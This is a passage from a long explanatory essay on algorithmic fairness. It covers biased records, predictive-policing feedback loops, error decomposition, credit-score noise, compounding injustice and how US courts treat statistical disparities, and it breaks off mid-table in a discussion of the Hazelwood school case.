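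The researchers call the 7.9-point gap discrimination. But it is a gap in error rates, which doesn't by itself show a double standard.

The study is more helpful on whether the base rates really differ. Among defendants whom judges released, 27% of White people and 34% of Black people committed misconduct. Correcting for the judges' choices about whom to release widened this gap from about 7 points to 9, so those choices did not create it. This supports a real difference in the outcome as the researchers defined it. But that outcome includes new arrests, so closer policing of Black people could still account for some of the gap.

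In a follow-up, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) found that a simpler model's risk scores were 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for selective labels reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed this gap.

The researchers then removed the gap by adjusting each predictor. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than White defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so the researchers subtracted that difference. Correcting for selection had made the model more accurate, and removing the racial gap reversed a little of that gain. The final model's error was still 12.1% lower than the original's. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch" because both fairness and accuracy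 improved.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol. Biased arrests are therefore less likely to explain the findings, although this check doesn't directly test the 9-point difference in base rates.

### Checking the records against other evidence

The simplest check is to look for the outcome in a random sample. In the benefits example, the agency could thoroughly investigate 400 people chosen at random from each group. It would expect to find about 80 offenders in each, and that result would show that the recorded gap came from differences in detection. Even if the investigations missed some offenders, the comparison would still be valid if they missed the same share in both groups. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject to see how many repay. However, the agency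 would investigate many innocent people, and the lender would make more bad loans.

Surveys of crime victims can reveal offences that nobody reported to the police. They are less useful for offences without an obvious victim, such as drug possession. Victims also often don't know who the offender was, and local comparisons are difficult because large surveys usually produce national estimates.

When the label is someone's judgment, such as a manager's rating, an employer can ask new reviewers to rate the same work without knowing who did it. If the new ratings are higher mainly for one group, the original ratings were probably biased against that group. This won't work if the reviewers see only the manager's notes and the notes are biased too. In that case, a second measure of the outcome can help, as the medical records did in the health study.

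In Oakland, California, police records of drug crime did not match a separate estimate of drug use. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in 2010 with estimates of where drug users lived. The estimates combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents were mostly non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, but estimated rates of drug use were roughly the same across the city and between racial groups.

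The two measures don't cover exactly the same thing, because some people use drugs away from home and police also record drug sales, which may be concentrated in a few places. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession. Sales could therefore explain some of the difference between neighbourhoods, but a 200-fold gap is far too large to treat arrests as a reasonable measure of drug use.

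An agency that knows its detection rates can correct its records by dividing each group's recorded rate by its detection rate. Here, 5% divided by 0.25 and 10% divided by 0.5 both give 20%. This correction uses group membership, which may count as disparate treatment in the United States. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) argues that under European law, correcting a measurement bias is often a way to avoid discrimination and should not automatically count as preferential treatment.

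### When predictions shape the next set of records

A biased record can get worse if an agency uses it to decide where to look next. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Each day they send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and it finds 10 incidents wherever it goes. After 30 days, the records contain 360 incidents from the first district and still 40 from the second. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 90%, while its share of actual crime is still half.

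Reports from the public slow this process. If residents of each district also report 5 incidents a day, the totals after 30 days are 510 and 190, and the first district's share is 73%. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) proves in a mathematical model why such loops occur, and finds that reported incidents can weaken a loop but can't remove it on their own.

They also showed that police can learn the true crime rates by changing the data they give the model, for example by giving less weight to incidents from places they patrol more often. If a patrol goes to one district nine days out of ten and to the other on the tenth, each incident it finds in the first district should count one-ninth as much. Police still need to patrol both districts some of the time, since weighting can't replace observations they never made.

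Lum and Isaac simulated a feedback loop using Oakland's drug records and an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police. Even without feedback, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people. The researchers then assumed that extra patrols would increase the crime recorded in targeted areas by 20%. As the new records fed into later predictions, the algorithm increasingly predicted that crime would be concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

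This study was a simulation that assumed the 20% increase. The Markup (2021), a technology news organisation, notes that the study didn't use predictions from a system that police had deployed. PredPol also didn't forecast drug crime. Lum answers that any reasonable model would behave similarly if its data reflected where police had looked.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports more reassuring results from a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received one of two maps, chosen at random, showing 20 small areas to patrol. An algorithm made one map and a police analyst made the other. The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's target areas as in the analyst's, but more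 crime occurred there too, and arrests per crime were no higher.

According to The Markup, this research came from PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether arrests were biased to begin with, so the algorithm and the analysts could have shared a bias. Switching maps from day to day is also a poor way to detect a feedback loop that builds up over months, because any gradual change in the records would affect days with either map.

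The trial's algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which come mostly from the public. Patrols affect these reports less than they affect drug arrests, so a feedback loop is less likely. The reports can still be biased if people in some neighbourhoods are less willing to call the police.

Insurance may have a similar problem. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 American civil enforcement actions over algorithms in real use. In one, homeowners in the Midwest allege that State Farm's software predicted more fraud by Black policyholders and so subjected their claims to greater scrutiny. If an insurer trains such software on fraud its investigators have found, extra scrutiny of one group will produce more recorded fraud in that group, even if both groups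 commit fraud equally often. The allegation doesn't establish that this happened at State Farm. An insurer could check for this by investigating a random sample of claims, including those its software rated as safe.

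## When the data describe one group less well than another

A lender's repayment records can be correct in every detail and still lead to worse predictions for one group than for another. A model can predict well for a small group and badly for a group with plenty of records, so the cause is not always under-representation (too few training records from a group), which critics often blame.

### When a small share matters

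Suppose a lender predicts repayment from income alone, and 70% of borrowers earning $40,000 repay, whichever group they belong to. A model trained on enough of these borrowers' records will estimate their chance of repaying at about 70%, whether the minority group supplies half of the records or 1%, because the pattern in the majority's records also holds for the minority.

Now suppose that at this income 70% of majority borrowers repay but 80% of minority borrowers do, perhaps because more of them can get help from relatives. The majority supplies 90% of the records. A model that pools the two groups will estimate

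0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 80% = 71%.

This estimate is one percentage point too high for the majority and nine points too low for the minority. If the lender requires a 75% chance of repayment, it will reject everyone at this income, including minority applicants who meet its standard.

Ten times as many records in the same proportions would still give 71%. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves more generally that raising a group's share of the data raises a pooled model's estimates exactly where that group's members are more likely to have the outcome than other people with the same predictors. Under certain conditions, unequal group sizes can therefore create a gap by themselves.

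The mistake can also favour the minority. If only 60% of minority borrowers repaid, the pooled estimate would be 69%, nine points too high for them.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a model's average error for each group into three parts:

- *Noise* is the error that would remain even if the model made the best possible use of its predictors.
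- *Bias* measures how far the model's typical prediction is from that best possible one. In this technical sense, the word has nothing to do with prejudice.
- *Variance* measures how much predictions change by chance from one training sample to another.

For squared error, the three parts add up to the total, so the gap between two groups is

error gap = gap in noise + gap in bias + gap in variance.

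In the example, noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the majority and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the minority. Bias is 0.01² = 0.0001 for the majority and 0.09² = 0.0081 for the minority. With a very large training sample, variance is close to zero, so the total error is 0.2101 for the majority and 0.1681 for the minority. An auditor who compared only these totals would think the model served the minority better, even though it seriously underrates only minority borrowers.

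Each part has its own remedy. The remedy for a gap in bias is a different model, such as one that can fit a separate repayment rate for each group. Using group membership this way, like using it to correct biased records, may be disparate treatment in the United States, but Weerts and colleagues argue that European law need not treat it as preferential.

The remedy for a gap in variance is more data. If the lender estimated the minority's repayment rate from 16 minority borrowers, the estimate would typically miss by about 10 points, more than the pooled model's nine. With 400 borrowers, it would typically miss by about two. Chen and colleagues found in early trials that separate models had higher error rates for both groups because each model had fewer records to learn from.

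When noise differs between groups, the remedy is better predictor variables. Chen and colleagues prove that without new information, a model can equalise the groups' expected errors only by predicting less well than it could.

The researchers applied the division to census records of 32,561 people, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the women and 39% of the men who earned that much. When they increased the training sample from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap shrank by 40%. They estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Women were much less likely than men to earn more than $50,000, so some gap in error rates is unsurprising.

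Another of their models used clinical notes to predict which of 25,879 intensive care patients would die in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the sample and Hispanic patients 3%, yet the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients. Its error rates for Hispanic and Black patients differed greatly, although 10.3% of Hispanic patients and 10.9% of Black patients died. Neither the number of records nor the base rate explains that difference. The researchers then looked for types of patient with especially large gaps in error rates between ethnic groups. Among cancer patients, the rates ranged from 12% to 30%, which suggests that a hospital might look for more informative predictors for those patients.

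Chen and colleagues call all these gaps discrimination as a working assumption, but they acknowledge that a difference in accuracy may not be discriminatory in some settings.

### When balancing the data doesn't help

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested how much a group's share of the training data affects accuracy. They took models that already had some training and trained them further on chest X-rays, skin images or online comments. For each characteristic, such as a patient's age, they made 11 training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%.

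The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its further training included only older patients or none. By contrast, the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any of them. Performance barely improved for some of the groups on which the original models did worst, even as those groups' share of the data rose, so balancing the data would not have fixed the problem. Alloula and colleagues think the difference depends on how similarly a model represents the groups internally. If the representations are close, what the model learns from one group also helps it with the other. They call their evidence for this explanation preliminary.

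In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all of a disadvantaged group's records from the training data in seven datasets, but kept the group in the test data. They concluded that under-representation does less harm than researchers usually assume, and that wrong labels combined with predictors that reveal group membership can do much more. However, they tested against the original labels, which may themselves be biased in one of the datasets, COMPAS.

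Balancing can also make predictions worse for some people. A common method, reweighting, makes each record from a small group count for more during training. If the lender gave its two groups equal weight, its estimate would rise from 71% to 75%. That is five points too low for the minority and five too high for the majority, for whom the estimate was previously one point too high.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulations of models that predict whether an event will happen to someone. Under some conditions, reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between groups mainly by making the model miss more cases in one group. The effect was strongest when that group was a minority. Its rate of missed cases rose by 6 percentage points, which accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness.

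### Cleary's test

Researchers in educational testing faced the same questions in the 1960s, when critics pointed to differences in average scores between Black and White students. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) proposed that a test is biased for a group if its predictions of the outcome it was designed to predict are consistently too high or too low for that group. Her definition became widely known after she published it in a journal in 1968.

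To apply this test to a college entrance exam, a researcher plots students' later grades against their exam scores and fits a line for each group. If the lines coincide, a given score predicts the same grades for every group, however far apart the groups' average scores are. If one group's line is higher, a single line fitted to all students will predict grades that are too low for that group. The lender's pooled model would fail this test because minority borrowers repay more often than it predicts.

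Cleary compared Black and White students at three integrated colleges. At the two in the eastern United States, the regression lines used to predict grades did not differ significantly between the groups. At the third, a single line fitted to both groups predicted higher grades than Black students earned, so the error was in their favour.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, similarly treat a difference in group scores as a reason to examine a test more closely, but not as sufficient evidence that the test is biased.

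One of several known weaknesses of Cleary's test is that random error in the scores can separate the lines even when the scores measure ability the same way in both groups. In the example of Phelps's employer, average ability at the same score was five points higher in group A than in group B, so Cleary's test would indicate bias against group A. Yet people with the same true ability had the same average score in both groups. The result depends on whether one compares people with the same score or people with the same ability.

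Reilly (1973) noted in *A Note on Minority Group Test Bias Studies* that under certain conditions the groups' regression lines will differ even if the test and the outcome are equivalent versions of the same exam. Kane and Mroch (2020) explain in *Orthogonal Regression, the Cleary Criterion, and Lord's Paradox* that ordinary regression assumes the test score contains no error. The same effect occurs in predictive models. According to *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019), random error in a predictor flattens the fitted line, which makes predictions worse for a group whose average is far from the overall average.

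A real fault in the test can look the same. *Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations* points out that a common line can be wrong in both height and slope when a test measures a skill differently in different groups. The groups' lines can also differ because of something the test was never meant to measure, such as how many hours students work to pay for college.

Matching lines also don't prove that a test is fair. If teachers mark one group's work too harshly and the test underrates the same students, the two errors can cancel out. A real difference can also go undetected in a small sample. And because Cleary's test checks for consistent errors, a score can pass it while being much less informative about one group. A lender that predicted the group's average repayment rate for everyone in group B, as the neighbourhood lender did, would pass.

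### Noisy credit records

American credit scores have a milder version of this problem. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million people to property and demographic data. They tested how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan, within two years.

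The AUC measures accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

A gap in AUC does not always mean that a lender has worse information about one group. The three-band lender's scores are exactly right in both groups, but the AUC is 0.75 in group A and 0.72 in group B because the groups contain different mixes of applicants. Blattner and Nelson therefore also built a model of mortgage lending that allowed the groups to differ in underlying risk. Using this model, they estimated that the standard deviation of the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants.

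To find the source of the problem, they trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, 23% of whom belonged to minorities, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Giving the groups equal weight barely changed the gap in accuracy, and neither did training a separate model for each group. This points to noise in Chen and colleagues' sense, since a better-fitted model would not have closed the gap.

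About half of the gap came from differences in people's credit files. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have defaulted before, which makes future defaults harder to predict. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict.

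The researchers estimate that if credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the increase would come from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have accepted. For low-income applicants, however, the approval gap would shrink by only 0.8 points. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how risk is distributed and how lenders compete, and the researchers had to infer applicants' ethnicity from names and addresses.

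The study found that lenders appear to have held both groups to about the same standard. Banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well they serve poorer areas, so the extra loans go to people near the approval threshold. Among these marginal borrowers, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted. Much of the approval gap came from lenders having poorer information about one group. This problem can sustain itself, because people who are refused credit have fewer chances to build a credit record.

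### Checking accuracy as well as approvals

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) argue in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* that American regulators overlook differential validity, which means that a lender is better at identifying creditworthy applicants in one group than in another. They reviewed regulations, enforcement actions and lawsuits, and found that these focused almost entirely on gaps in approvals and prices. One common measure, the adverse impact ratio, divides a protected group's approval rate by a comparison group's. Caro and colleagues want regulators to look for differential validity as well.

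Suppose a lender uses a highly accurate score for one group and approves applicants from the other at random. Each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay, and the lender approves 500 from each. In the first group, nearly all the loans go to people who repay. In the second, the lender refuses about 250 applicants who would repay and gives loans to about 250 who can't. The approval rates are equal, so the adverse impact ratio does not indicate a problem. A lender could make matters worse by approving members of one group at random to close an approval gap.

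Caro and colleagues support their proposal by citing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whose stated purpose is to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers". In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also required the online lender Upstart to test its model's predictive accuracy for different groups.

For simplicity, they measure validity by the share of good payers the lender approves. The selective labels problem makes this share hard to calculate. They also concede that greater accuracy can widen an approval gap. If only 300 people in the second group would repay, a lender using the coin would approve 500 applicants, including about 150 of the good payers. With a perfect score, the lender would approve all 300 good payers and nobody else. Twice as many creditworthy people would get loans, but the group's approval rate would fall from 50% to 30%.

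Their measure also has the same weakness as other error rates. It would show a gap for the three-band lender, even though the lender's scores are equally reliable for both groups.

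## When a real difference has an unjust cause

Accurate records and equally good predictions for both groups don't settle whether a lender's decision is just. Suppose a man has a low income because employers turned him down for better jobs on account of his race. His low income makes it harder for him to repay a loan. A lender that measures his income correctly and applies one threshold to everyone may refuse him as a result of what those employers did. The lender could be discriminating, passing on the employers' injustice, or doing neither. Hedden's argument that a prediction can be fair to both groups doesn't settle which, because a lender can use a fair prediction unjustly.

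### Two readings of one gap

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace many disagreements about fairness to rarely stated assumptions. They distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's ability to succeed at college, from the available measurements, such as exam scores. Nobody can observe the quality directly, so anyone who calls a decision fair must assume something about it.

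One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements closely reflect the quality being measured. The other, "we're all equal", is that the quality is distributed in nearly the same way in every group, even if the measurements differ between groups.

Suppose 40% of applicants from one group and 20% from another score above a college's cut-off. If the scores measure ability accurately, the college should treat applicants with similar scores alike, and admission rates of 40% and 20% are fair. If the groups are equally able and something has distorted the scores, the college should admit the same share of each group, which requires two cut-offs. A single cut-off would penalise a group that the exam underrates. But as Friedler and colleagues point out, equal admission rates would discriminate against the abler group if the groups really differed. The exam could also exaggerate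 a real difference.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that these assumptions matter more than whether a fairness measure compares individuals or groups, because both kinds of measure can rest on either assumption.

Neither assumption, read as a factual claim, addresses a difference that is accurately recorded but has an unjust cause. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ but the college should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from circumstances outside applicants' control, such as the quality of local schools. The mathematics is the same, but a better exam couldn't refute the moral claim. Its appeal depends partly on the college's goal. A college that wants to reward innate potential has more reason to discount differences caused by unequal schooling than one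 that selects for achievement at the time of admission.

### Compounding an injustice

Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that everyone has a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. By her definition, a decision-maker compounds an injustice when they act on it or its immediate effects and so add to the harm.

Hellman's clearest example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner abused her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die while the policy is in force, so the higher price accurately reflects her risk. But the woman then suffers financially as well as physically. According to a 2015 law article that Hellman cites, 42 American states had banned at least some insurance discrimination against such victims.

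Hellman also describes a job applicant who lacks skills because the state underfunded her school. The employer could reply that the state is responsible, and that the employer would reject anyone with the same skills. Hellman agrees that the state is more to blame. But she holds the employer partly responsible for the further harm, because it chose which skills to require and how much each should count, knowing that some applicants had attended worse schools.

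Other reasons can outweigh this one. Employers have good grounds for wanting skilled workers, and Hellman accepts that her principle may help only applicants who fall just short. Applying it also requires evidence, beyond the gap itself, that injustice probably caused the difference. Her objection is therefore compatible with the view that a disparity doesn't prove discrimination, but a lender with accurate data would still have to ask where the difference came from.

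Changing the predictors may not avoid the problem. If a lender replaced income with credit history, health and marital status, discrimination at work could have affected all of those too. Hellman thinks designers would have to deliberately look for predictors less affected by the earlier injustice.

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a distinct wrong. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), he imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner fails because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The state would find the test just as useful if nobody had ever abused a child, so Eidelson thinks the state isn't exploiting the abuse. He thinks it owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his circumstances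 and equally dangerous. Hellman answered that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions.

Eidelson's own objection to accurate selection is about its consequences. When race is strongly associated with wealth and jobs, people start to use race as a sign of both. Disadvantage also spreads through segregated neighbourhoods and social networks. Choosing the candidates with the best predicted performance keeps this pattern going, and he considers that a reason to choose differently even if the pattern had arisen innocently. His argument doesn't depend on tracing the cause of a particular person's disadvantage, but the alternative must help. He accepts that looser lending criteria might not help if many of the new borrowers lost their homes.

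### Measures that preserve a difference

The pandemic prevented exams in England in 2020, so the regulator, Ofqual, graded pupils using an algorithm that relied on each school's past results. Strong pupils at schools with weak results got lower grades than they deserved. Officials then raised grades to match teachers' predictions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that this corrected the technical fault but not the unequal education behind the schools' results.

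They classify fairness measures by whether a perfect predictor would always satisfy them. If the three-band lender could foresee every repayment, it would approve all 740 good payers in group A and all 590 in group B. It would make no mistakes in either group, so it would pass every test that compares error rates. But its approval rates would still be 74% and 59%, so it would fail demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates.

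Wachter and colleagues call a measure "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor always satisfies it, because using such a measure means accepting the differences in the labels. They call the other measures "bias transforming", because using them requires choosing which differences should remain. They count 13 of 20 common measures as bias preserving, although two of these qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected characteristic.

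Calling the difference "bias" implies that it is unjust, but the perfect-predictor test doesn't show whether it is. A perfect forecast of lifespans, for example, would preserve the gap between women and men. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that bias-transforming measures also carry risks. Requiring equal loan approvals, for instance, could drive more people in a disadvantaged group into bankruptcy.

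### How much earlier decisions contribute

To find out whether injustice produced a difference, researchers must look beyond the final decision. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) divides total discrimination into two parts. The direct part is the effect of group membership on a decision when everything else about the applicants is the same. The systemic part comes from direct discrimination in other decisions, which changed what applicants could offer. An earlier version of the paper uses the example of equally qualified job applicants. If discriminatory policing gives more of the Black applicants criminal records, an employer that applies the same rule about records to everyone will reject more of them.

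Suppose an employer calls back 30% of White applicants with experience and 20% of those without it, and calls back Black applicants at rates 4 points lower in each case. Because of earlier discrimination, 60% of White applicants but only 40% of Black applicants have experience. The overall callback rates are then 26% and 20%. Of the 6-point gap, 4 points are direct and 2 are systemic. Comparing applicants with the same experience would show only the 4 direct points.

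Bohren and colleagues measured both parts by sending invented applications to American automotive firms, using names that suggested the applicant was Black or White. Among applicants with no experience, those with distinctively White names were 13 percentage points, or 90%, more likely to get a callback. One previous job raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 10 points. Among applicants with a previous job, the gap was 4 points.

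The researchers then estimated how discrimination in the first round would affect who had experience in the second, using the number of openings in each area and a survey of hiring managers about how often callbacks led to jobs. About half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic, and looking only at direct discrimination would have missed it. The systemic part was smaller where there were very few or very many openings, presumably because either hardly anyone or nearly everyone could get a first job.

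A model that ignored names but rewarded experience would remove the direct discrimination and keep the systemic part. Systemic discrimination may not account for half of other hiring gaps, because the researchers chose these firms after an earlier study found especially high discrimination there. The systemic half also depends on their estimates of how callbacks turn into jobs. The total doesn't show how much responsibility the second employer has for what the first one did.

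### Does every lasting gap show discrimination?

On a stronger view, a lasting racial gap is entirely the result of discrimination. In 1986 the economist Glen Cain set out two measures of discrimination, and the broader one reflects this view. It is the raw difference in outcomes, with any difference in workers' productivity attributed to discrimination before they entered the labour market. Bohren and colleagues say that most sociological studies of systemic discrimination can be understood as using this measure.

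The view is somewhat persuasive for racial gaps in the United States. Glenn Loury, in a passage Eidelson quotes, argued that unequal outcomes are no surprise in a society that inherited a racial hierarchy, because people's opportunities depend on social connections that are divided by race.

As a general rule, though, it would count too many differences as discrimination. Bohren and colleagues object that the broad measure also includes differences that discrimination didn't cause, such as physical ones. A group with many recent immigrants might likewise have shorter credit histories only because those members arrived recently.

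A lasting gap also doesn't show that any current policy is discriminatory. Suppose past exclusion created a 40-point gap, and the gap halves with each generation after the exclusion ends. Two generations later, it is still 10 points.

Discrimination could be defined to include any policy that leaves a gap in place. A gap would then prove discrimination by definition, but it would not be evidence of anything further. This definition also fails to distinguish policies that differ a great deal. If the three-band lender started using rent records, the gap in its approval rates would shrink from 30 points to 18, but its policy would count as discriminatory both before and after the change.

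### When a loan does harm

Lending to more people from a disadvantaged group can make the group worse off if many of them default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) models this by calculating how one round of lending changes a group's average credit score.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. For someone whose chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change is

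50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 100.

This is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. Borrowers in the three-band lender's top band gain 35 points on average, those in the middle band gain 5, and those in the bottom band lose 40. If the scores of people who are refused stay the same, the results for group B are:

| Policy | Approved in group B | Average change in group B's scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
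| One threshold of 60% | 500 of 1,000 | +8.5 |
| Group B's approval rate raised to group A's 80% | 800 of 1,000 | −3.5 |
| One threshold of 80% | 200 of 1,000 | +7 |
| Group B's approval rate raised to group A's 50% | 500 of 1,000 | +8.5 |
| One threshold of 60%, with rent records | 700 of 1,000 | +14 |

Requiring equal approval rates harms group B if the lender starts with a threshold of 60%, because the extra loans go to people in the bottom band, but helps the group if the lender starts with 80%, because the extra loans go to people in the middle band. Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal approval rates, either overall or among good payers, can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Their experiments with American credit scores from 2003 matched these predictions.

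They also found that the fairness requirements cause a decline under fewer conditions when there is measurement error. If the lender's records underrated group B, and the 300 extra borrowers from the bottom band really had a 70% chance of repaying, the group's average score would rise by 10 points instead of falling by 3.5.

The model leaves out some of what matters to borrowers. It uses the credit score to stand for financial well-being, as *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) notes, but a loan may be worth having for other reasons. Refusals can also lower scores, as *FairSense* (2025) notes, because rejected applicants may apply elsewhere and undergo more credit checks. In the example, however, a loan would be the better result for someone in the bottom band only if a refusal lowered their score by more than 40 points.

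Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could aim directly at improving a group's scores while still meeting its financial needs. In the example, using rent records helps group B more than equalizing approval rates does, because the lender can identify 200 people in the group's bottom band who have an 85% chance of repaying.

### Changing the prediction or the response

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. She argues that if police arrested Black people more often, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for Black people, whether a model or a judge makes it. Removing predictors associated with race, or forcing forecasts to be equal across racial groups, makes the forecasts less accurate without changing anyone's circumstances. Returning the decision to judges only makes the inequality harder to see.

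Mayson thinks courts should not predict serious crime without data that represent it fairly. Where the data are good enough, she would leave the forecast unchanged but have courts offer high-risk people support instead of detention whenever possible. For instance, a court might arrange transport to a hearing for a defendant who is likely to miss it.

Her argument is weaker against changing decisions than against changing forecasts, because some decisions alter people's circumstances. In the hiring experiment, a first job improved an applicant's chance of getting a second, and in Coate and Loury's model, employers' willingness to hire affected whether people trained. An employer could therefore keep an accurate forecast and still give some applicants a chance that the forecast alone wouldn't justify.

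Hellman suggests that the life insurer could spread the cost of covering abuse victims by charging all its customers slightly more. But an insurer that did this alone would lose customers to cheaper competitors, so she thinks a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

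## What a disparity proves in United States law

American courts use group statistics as evidence that someone meant to treat one group worse. In a disparate impact case, a statistical disparity between groups is the first of several things a claimant must establish.

### Gaps as evidence of intent

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids governments to discriminate intentionally. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., challenged a verbal skills test that they failed about four times as often as White applicants. The Supreme Court held that a neutral rule doesn't violate the Constitution merely because it affects one race more than another. Claimants must trace the rule to a discriminatory purpose.

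A gap can still help prove discriminatory purpose. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, rejects most disparate impact liability but accepts that unequal results may be evidence of motive. It adds that the strength of this evidence depends partly on the reason the decision-maker gives for the policy.

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that even a detailed statistical study did not prove racial discrimination in an individual death sentence. Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a White police officer. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases, which took 39 other factors into account. The odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants charged with killing White people as for those charged with killing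 Black people. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against him because the study didn't show that anyone in his case had acted out of racial bias. The majority reasoned that every jury is different and weighs many facts particular to the case.

This reasoning applies less well to a predictive model. A single model scores everyone by the same rule, so its overall results are better evidence of how it treated each person than the decisions of hundreds of juries are. But a model has no intentions, so a claimant would still need evidence about the people who chose the label, the predictors and the threshold.

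Courts have given statistics more weight in employment cases. *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) concerned a trucking company with 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom 8 were Black and 5 were Hispanic. The government accused the company of a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, so it had to prove that discrimination was the company's regular procedure. The Court reasoned that fair hiring usually produces, over time, a workforce roughly similar to the local population, so a large and lasting gap needs an explanation. The government also had evidence of more than 40 individual instances of discrimination.

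The comparison with the local population was informative because many people can drive a truck or learn to. Few innocent explanations could account for a gap that large.

### Fifteen teachers out of 405

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a school district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. The Supreme Court held that "gross statistical disparities" alone may be prima facie proof of discrimination "in a proper case". The choice of comparison was harder because teaching requires a qualification. The Court held that the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market, but the two sides disagreed about which area that market covered.

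Over two school years the district hired 405 teachers, 15 of whom (3.7%) were Black. In the surrounding county, 5.7% of teachers were Black. Adding the city of St. Louis raised the figure to 15.4%. The district objected to including the city, which had a policy of trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black.

If hiring ignores race and a share *p* of the qualified teachers is Black, then an employer that makes *n* hires should expect *np* of them to be Black. The actual number will vary by chance, typically by about one standard deviation, which is

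√(*np*(1 − *p*)).

With *n* = 405 and *p* = 5.7%, the expected number of Black teachers hired is 23 and the standard deviation is 4.7. The district hired 8 fewer, a shortfall of 1.7 standard deviations. The table repeats the calculation for the other figure and for the 10% that Justice John Paul Stevens reported for some other districts in the county.

| Black share of qualified teachers | Expected Black hires | Standard deviation | Distance of the actual 15 from the expected number |
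| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% (county only) | 23 | 4.7 | 1.7 standard deviations |
| 10% (some nearby districts) | 41 | 6.0 | 4.2 standard deviations |
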